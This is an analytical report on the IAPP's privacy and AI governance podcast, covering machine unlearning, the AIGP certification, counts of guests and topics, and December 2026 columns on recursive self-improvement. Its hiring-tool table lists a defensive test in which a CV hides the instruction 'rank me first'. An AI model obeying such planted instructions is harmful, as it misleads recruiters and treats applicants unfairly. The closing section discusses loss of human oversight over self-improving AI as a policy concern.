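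Hutson and colleagues think that if regulators read the right to be forgotten literally, only structural removal and other methods with a mathematical guarantee are defensible. On *Discovery*, Hutson called it an open question whether regulators would accept approximate methods. He doubted that any company would retrain an entire model because one person asked. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) cites more skeptical work, which questions whether unlearning can ever fully deliver the right.

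Hutson sees a second use for unlearning. Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies, including the maker of a diet app for children, to delete models built with illegally collected data. A company that can prove it has removed the offending data might persuade a regulator not to demand that it delete the whole model. Hutson also said that companies often tell state attorneys general that removal is technically impossible, and he thinks the research shows otherwise. That seems right, but for the largest models the possible methods are either very expensive or don't fully remove the data.

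His most practical advice is for companies to record where their data came from and which models they trained on it, because without those records they will struggle to remove anything. He called unlearning "not a silver bullet" and also wanted laws that limit data collection, so that people do not have to send deletion requests to a thousand companies.

### Privacy in robots

Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, discussed robots on 25 April 2025. A robot with cameras and microphones collects data as it moves, often from people who never agreed to it and have no screen on which to read a privacy notice. She had written for the IAPP that existing protections "may be insufficient for human-robot interactions". According to the IAPP, she had also helped create a privacy framework for robot designers. The episode is useful to companies that use robots in warehouses or hospitals, but has little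 to do with most office software.

### A company about to deploy a hiring tool

Suppose a company has bought software that ranks CVs and answers recruiters' questions about applicants, and plans to start using it in two months. The table matches the main steps to the episodes, based on the episodes' published descriptions and the guests' related work.

| Step | Most useful episode |
|---|---|
| Name a person who can stop the launch, and set rules for use | Schwartz, February 2023 |
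| List the people the tool could harm, and how | Schwartz, February 2023 |
| Watch recruiters use it on realistic CVs | Schwartz, August 2024 |
| Attack it, for example with a CV that hides the instruction "rank me first" | Leong, November 2024 |
| Record the tests, results and approvals | Leong and Burt, November 2025 |
| Answer a rejected applicant who wants their data deleted | Hutson, March 2026 |
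| Compare how often the tool shortlists different groups | None |
| Agree with the seller on who fixes faults and who pays | None |
| Tell applicants about the tool and hear their complaints | None |
| Check the tool regularly after launch | None in detail |

The most important gap in the episodes is how to compare a system's results between groups. Say 200 women and 200 men apply, and the software shortlists 30 of the women and 50 of the men. The rates are 15 and 25 percent, so women are shortlisted at 0.6 times the rate of men. Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, though it does not prove discrimination. Schwartz specialized in AI bias at NIST and may well have mentioned tests like this, but no episode is about how to run one.

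Hutson's episode also shows why the company would have to ask the seller about unlearning before signing the contract. If the seller trained the model on old CVs, the company can delete its own copy of an applicant's file but cannot change the model.

### Evidence and commercial interests

These guests describe procedures that a listener could start using the same week, but there is little sign that they reported measured results. Schwartz appeared both times near the start of a project, four weeks after the framework's release and two months before ARIA's pilot. The podcast did not have her or her colleagues back when the pilot's results came out. Leong's results belong to her clients, who have good reasons to keep them private. No episode in this group featured a company that had applied these steps to a hiring tool or chatbot and could say how many faults it found, what the work cost and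 whether the tool worked better afterwards.

Some of the guests also had a commercial interest in the subject. Leong and Burt earn their living helping companies with AI governance, so they are unlikely to tell listeners that a small company can manage with a simple spreadsheet. Their experience with many clients is still valuable, and more varied than that of a privacy officer at one company. Schwartz had no product to sell, but she was explaining her own agency's work. Hutson wants companies to adopt unlearning and has advised some of them, but he was the most open about what his subject cannot do.

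The guests also come from a small circle. Schwartz, Burt and others co-wrote a 2022 paper on AI bias that NIST lists, so agreement between the two guests should not count as two independent opinions.

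## How the podcast serves the IAPP's AI governance work, and what it leaves out

Brenda Leong, who came on the show twice to talk about testing and managing AI, was on the first advisory board of the IAPP's AI Governance Center in May 2023 and is on the current one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who discussed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with Bracy three months after the center opened, is also on the current board. The center trains and certifies people for the kind of work the podcast's AI episodes describe, so the show helps build interest in the training and certification the IAPP sells.

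### The AI Governance Center

The IAPP's board of directors approved the center unanimously, according to an IAPP letter to its members. In its launch announcement, the IAPP (2023) argued that privacy staff were already doing much of the job, citing a survey it had run with the consultancy FTI. More than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on a privacy program, and more than 40 percent used their existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, called privacy staff well suited to the work, but the survey figures don't show that they were the best people for it.

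Ashley Casovan became the center's first managing director that October, five months after the launch. She had led development of the Canadian government's responsible AI policy, which the IAPP (2023) calls the first national policy of its kind, and then run the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute. Her duties include being the IAPP's "primary thought leader and public voice" on AI governance.

On 23 September 2024, the IAPP widened its mission to cover "the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility". On the same day, it dropped its full name in favor of the initials and opened a Cybersecurity Law Center under Jim Dempsey, a former podcast guest (IAPP, 2024). Its conferences changed more slowly. MLex's *IAPP Global Summit 2026* notes that the 2026 summit was the first with more than "privacy" in its title.

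The center's main product is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. On its *Certification* page, the IAPP recommends it to people in any industry who have to carry out AI governance. Candidates need to know the basics of AI systems, their effects, and how current and upcoming laws apply to them. The exam has 100 questions and takes two and three-quarter hours. Two hundred people took the first exam at an IAPP conference in Washington in April 2024, according to Swift (2024) in *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance*.

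The prices below come from the IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page and its price list for the October 2026 conference in Seattle. The standard exam price has not changed since 2024, when it appeared in Global Security Mag's *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification*.

| Item | Members | Nonmembers |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP exam, standard price | $649 | $799 |
| AIGP exam at the Seattle conference | $450 | $450 |
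| AIGP training at the Seattle conference | $1,545 | $1,745 |
| Training and exam together, Seattle | $1,645 | $1,845 |
| Renewal fee, every two years | Included in membership | $250 |

The IAPP does not seem to publish the number of AIGP holders. Its *AI governance professionals* (2024) gives the closest figure, reporting that the 10,000th AIGP training was sold in October 2024. Some buyers will not have passed the exam, and other people may have passed it without the course. Even at $1,000 each, 10,000 courses would have brought in $10 million, a large sum for a program whose exam had opened only six months earlier.

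The IAPP has also announced its 100,000th certification of any kind. But the recipient, Caitlyn Tobey of Medtronic, already had four others, so the number of people certified may be far lower than 100,000.

The center also produces books, research and events. Its textbook, *AI Governance: From Strategy to Execution*, came out at the Seattle conference. Most of the AI law trackers on the IAPP resources page are for members only, but the skills framework is open to nonmembers.

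The IAPP's *AI governance* page lists 18 advisers to the center, including lawyers at the large language model developers OpenAI and Cohere, the founder of the AI governance software company Credo AI, a professor at Oxford and a Singaporean regulator. The center also has corporate supporters. Transcend, a privacy software company, announced in *IAPP AI Governance Supporter* (2023) that it was the first to join at the top tier.

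### The interview with Casovan

Casovan was the guest on 5 September 2025 and talked to Bracy for 45 minutes at the IAPP's headquarters in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. In his introduction to *What makes an AI governance professional*, Bracy says they discussed the skills the job requires and what she was seeing as the job evolved. He also mentions the center's training, certification and conferences, the forthcoming textbook, and the skills framework she was still drafting. The introduction does not include her answers.

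She has shared some of her views elsewhere. When the AIGP launched, Global Security Mag quoted her as saying that certifications help establish a common level of competence, in line with industry practice, standards and coming regulation. Swift reported that her work for the Canadian government had convinced her that people must help oversee AI systems.

Bracy and Casovan both work for the IAPP, and they were discussing a profession that the IAPP was defining, training and examining. The introduction makes this clear. But a listener deciding whether to spend $799 on the exam would also want to hear from an employer who has hired people with and without the certificate. The closest the podcast came was an interview a month later with Ruby Zefo about building a privacy team at Uber. An outside guest might also have questioned the IAPP's claim to offer "the only globally trusted credentials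 in our fields".

### Earning credit by listening

An AIGP holder can count the Casovan interview toward keeping the certificate. Holders must earn 20 Continuing Professional Education (CPE) credits every two years on subjects the certification covers, or retake the exam. A credit is normally an hour of learning. The IAPP marks eligible episodes on its website, and listeners claim the credit on an online form.

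Under a policy the IAPP (2025) approved in June 2025, certification holders don't have to send proof when they claim credit. However, the IAPP audits a random selection of holders every month and permanently revokes the certification of anyone who claims credit for something they did not do.

The policy's list of activities does not include podcasts. The 19 episodes from January 2025 to April 2026 last just under 12 hours in total, and the six mainly about AI last just under four. If an hour of listening earns one credit, someone who heard all six would have about a fifth of the credits the AIGP requires.

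Members can earn the rest of their credits outside the IAPP. The IAPP accepts other organizations' courses and events, and gives one credit for every 40 pages of reading, up to five. People with more than one IAPP certification can apply the same credits to all of them. CPE credit is therefore hardly a reason to follow the show.

### A count of 20 episodes

The podcast's choice of guests and subjects reveals more about its priorities. The count below covers the 20 known episodes from 31 January 2025 to 25 June 2026 and is based on the IAPP's published episode descriptions.

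AI is an episode's main subject if the description presents the interview as being about AI, including robots that use it, and a partial subject if the description lists it as one of several topics. Passing mentions, such as "the AI era" or AI in a guest's list of specialties, do not count. Each guest's category is their main occupation at the time, or the one they had just left.

| Guest's occupation | Episodes | AI the main subject | AI a partial subject | Neither |
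|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official or lawmaker | 6 | Maroney | Inman-Grant, Guidera | Fitzpatrick, Talus, Kemp |
| Adviser at a law firm or consultancy | 5 | Leong and Burt | Tene, Klein | Baumgartner, Aw |
| Company privacy staff | 3 | Relford | None | Bolinger, Zefo |
| Academic | 3 | Hutson | Solove | Cranor |
| Other | 3 | Casovan, Caroli | Stoner | None |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Of the six episodes mainly about AI, five came out in 2025 and one in 2026. A few of the classifications are debatable. Tom Kemp's episode could count as partly about AI because he runs California's privacy agency, which was putting rules on automated decisions into effect. The table lists Stephen Bolinger, who made a documentary about the privacy profession, as company staff because the description calls him a long-time privacy professional, though without naming an employer.

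Ten of the 20 episodes were about laws, regulators, or government policy. Another five were about work inside organizations: privacy in robots, New York City's privacy office, Uber's privacy team, AI governance tools, and machine unlearning. The remaining five covered the profession, two books on privacy, and the effects of social media and AI on children.

The show leans toward compliance, if that includes news about laws people will have to follow. It spends less time on how to meet a particular legal duty. James Maroney and Laura Caroli, for example, discussed bills that had not yet passed.

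No guest worked on frontier AI safety, which aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, including misuse and loss of human control, and none of the 20 descriptions mentions catastrophic risk. No guest came from a digital rights group in this period either, though the law professor Dan Solove came on to discuss why asking consumers for consent has failed to protect their privacy.

At least five episodes had a guest with a formal role at the IAPP. Casovan is on its staff, and Leong advises the AI Governance Center. Kris Klein is the country leader for Canada, and Ulrich Baumgartner is the country leader for the German-speaking countries. Charmian Aw is on the publications advisory board.

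### The columns of December 2026

Two IAPP managing directors wrote about catastrophic risk in the first week of December 2026. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published on 2 December, says catastrophic risk is the main topic of discussion in the United States, especially on the coasts. She finds more concern elsewhere about systems already in use, which the EU AI Act addresses. She had just taken part in a panel at an IAPP congress in Brussels on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what their makers claim. People there worried that fear of catastrophe could draw attention away from current problems.

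Casovan writes that both camps want people to direct the growth of AI, stay involved throughout a system's life and carry out independent audits. She adds that developers in frontier laboratories should not make all the important decisions, because the people who buy, use and govern AI also shape it.

Two days later, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, wrote in *A view from DC* about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. Companies already use their best models to help build the next ones. He argues that this creates a problem for laws such as California's SB 53, which treat a model as a finished object that someone can inspect at set points. If models improve quickly inside a company, an inspection before release may come too late.

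Newer proposals would regulate the pace of development. A House bill, the RSI Safety Act, would require quarterly reports to the Commerce Department on how far research is automated and how closely people oversee it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the term "recursive self-improvement" is still loosely defined, which will make it hard to write into law.

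The two columns are hard to reconcile. Zweifel-Keegan quotes a November report in which METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could not rule out that AI research will soon speed up so much that people can no longer understand the risks and react to them. If that happened, keeping people involved, as Casovan recommends, would not be enough. The podcast could have explored this by interviewing someone from METR.

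The podcast could not have covered these proposals by June. But none of the 20 episodes was about SB 53, which became law in 2025, or the earlier California bill on frontier models, which had caused a long public fight.

### Possible reasons for the gap

There seems to be no published criticism of the podcast's choice of guests, so any explanation is inferred from the count and from what the IAPP says about itself.

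One possible reason is commercial. The IAPP sells training on the premise that trained staff can manage an organization's AI risks, which is less convincing if the worst risks arise inside a few laboratories where customers' compliance staff have no say. Large companies are also well represented on the IAPP's board. The IAPP (2026) announced that its new chair was Barbara Cosgrove of Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff. Jessica Lee, who leads OpenAI's privacy legal team, joined as a director, and other officers work for General Motors, Mastercard and GE HealthCare. The additions the IAPP announced for 2025 included Google's data protection officer. Companies like these benefit if people believe the companies' own staff can handle AI risk.

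There is no evidence that a director has ever influenced the choice of a guest, though. The link to OpenAI is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just published an essay on keeping people in control of AI, which Casovan cites.

The other likely reason is the audience. Most IAPP members probably work for organizations that buy AI or build it into their own products. A hospital's privacy officer cannot slow down an AI developer's training run, but may have to get the hospital's high-risk systems ready for the AI Act. Interviews with officials are useful for that work. Three of the six officials in the count were regulators: Kemp, Anu Talus of the European Data Protection Board and Julie Inman-Grant, Australia's eSafety commissioner. They have no obvious reason to play down the risks for the companies they oversee.

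The IAPP printed a claim to be "policy neutral" above both December columns. That gives this reading only modest support, because a podcast could be neutral about every bill it covered and still leave out a whole category of risk.

The audience probably explains more of the gap than the commercial interest does. The IAPP's articles have a similar emphasis to the podcast. Its *News* page listed 14 pieces from the second half of November 2026, and none of the headlines mentioned catastrophic risk. Nine of the pieces were analyses for members, on subjects such as tracking a company's AI use under the GDPR. Yet two senior employees wrote about catastrophic risk at length the following week, which would be odd if the IAPP were trying to keep the subject away from its customers. With about one episode a month, the podcast has much less room than the articles do for subjects outside IAPP members'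 daily work. The commercial interest is easier to see in the Casovan interview, which was partly about the IAPP's products.

Frontier safety may soon be part of that daily work for some members. The report on AI safety that California's governor received in November proposes that the state's newly regulated AI auditors help check how far companies have automated their research. People who already audit companies' use of data are likely candidates for those jobs.
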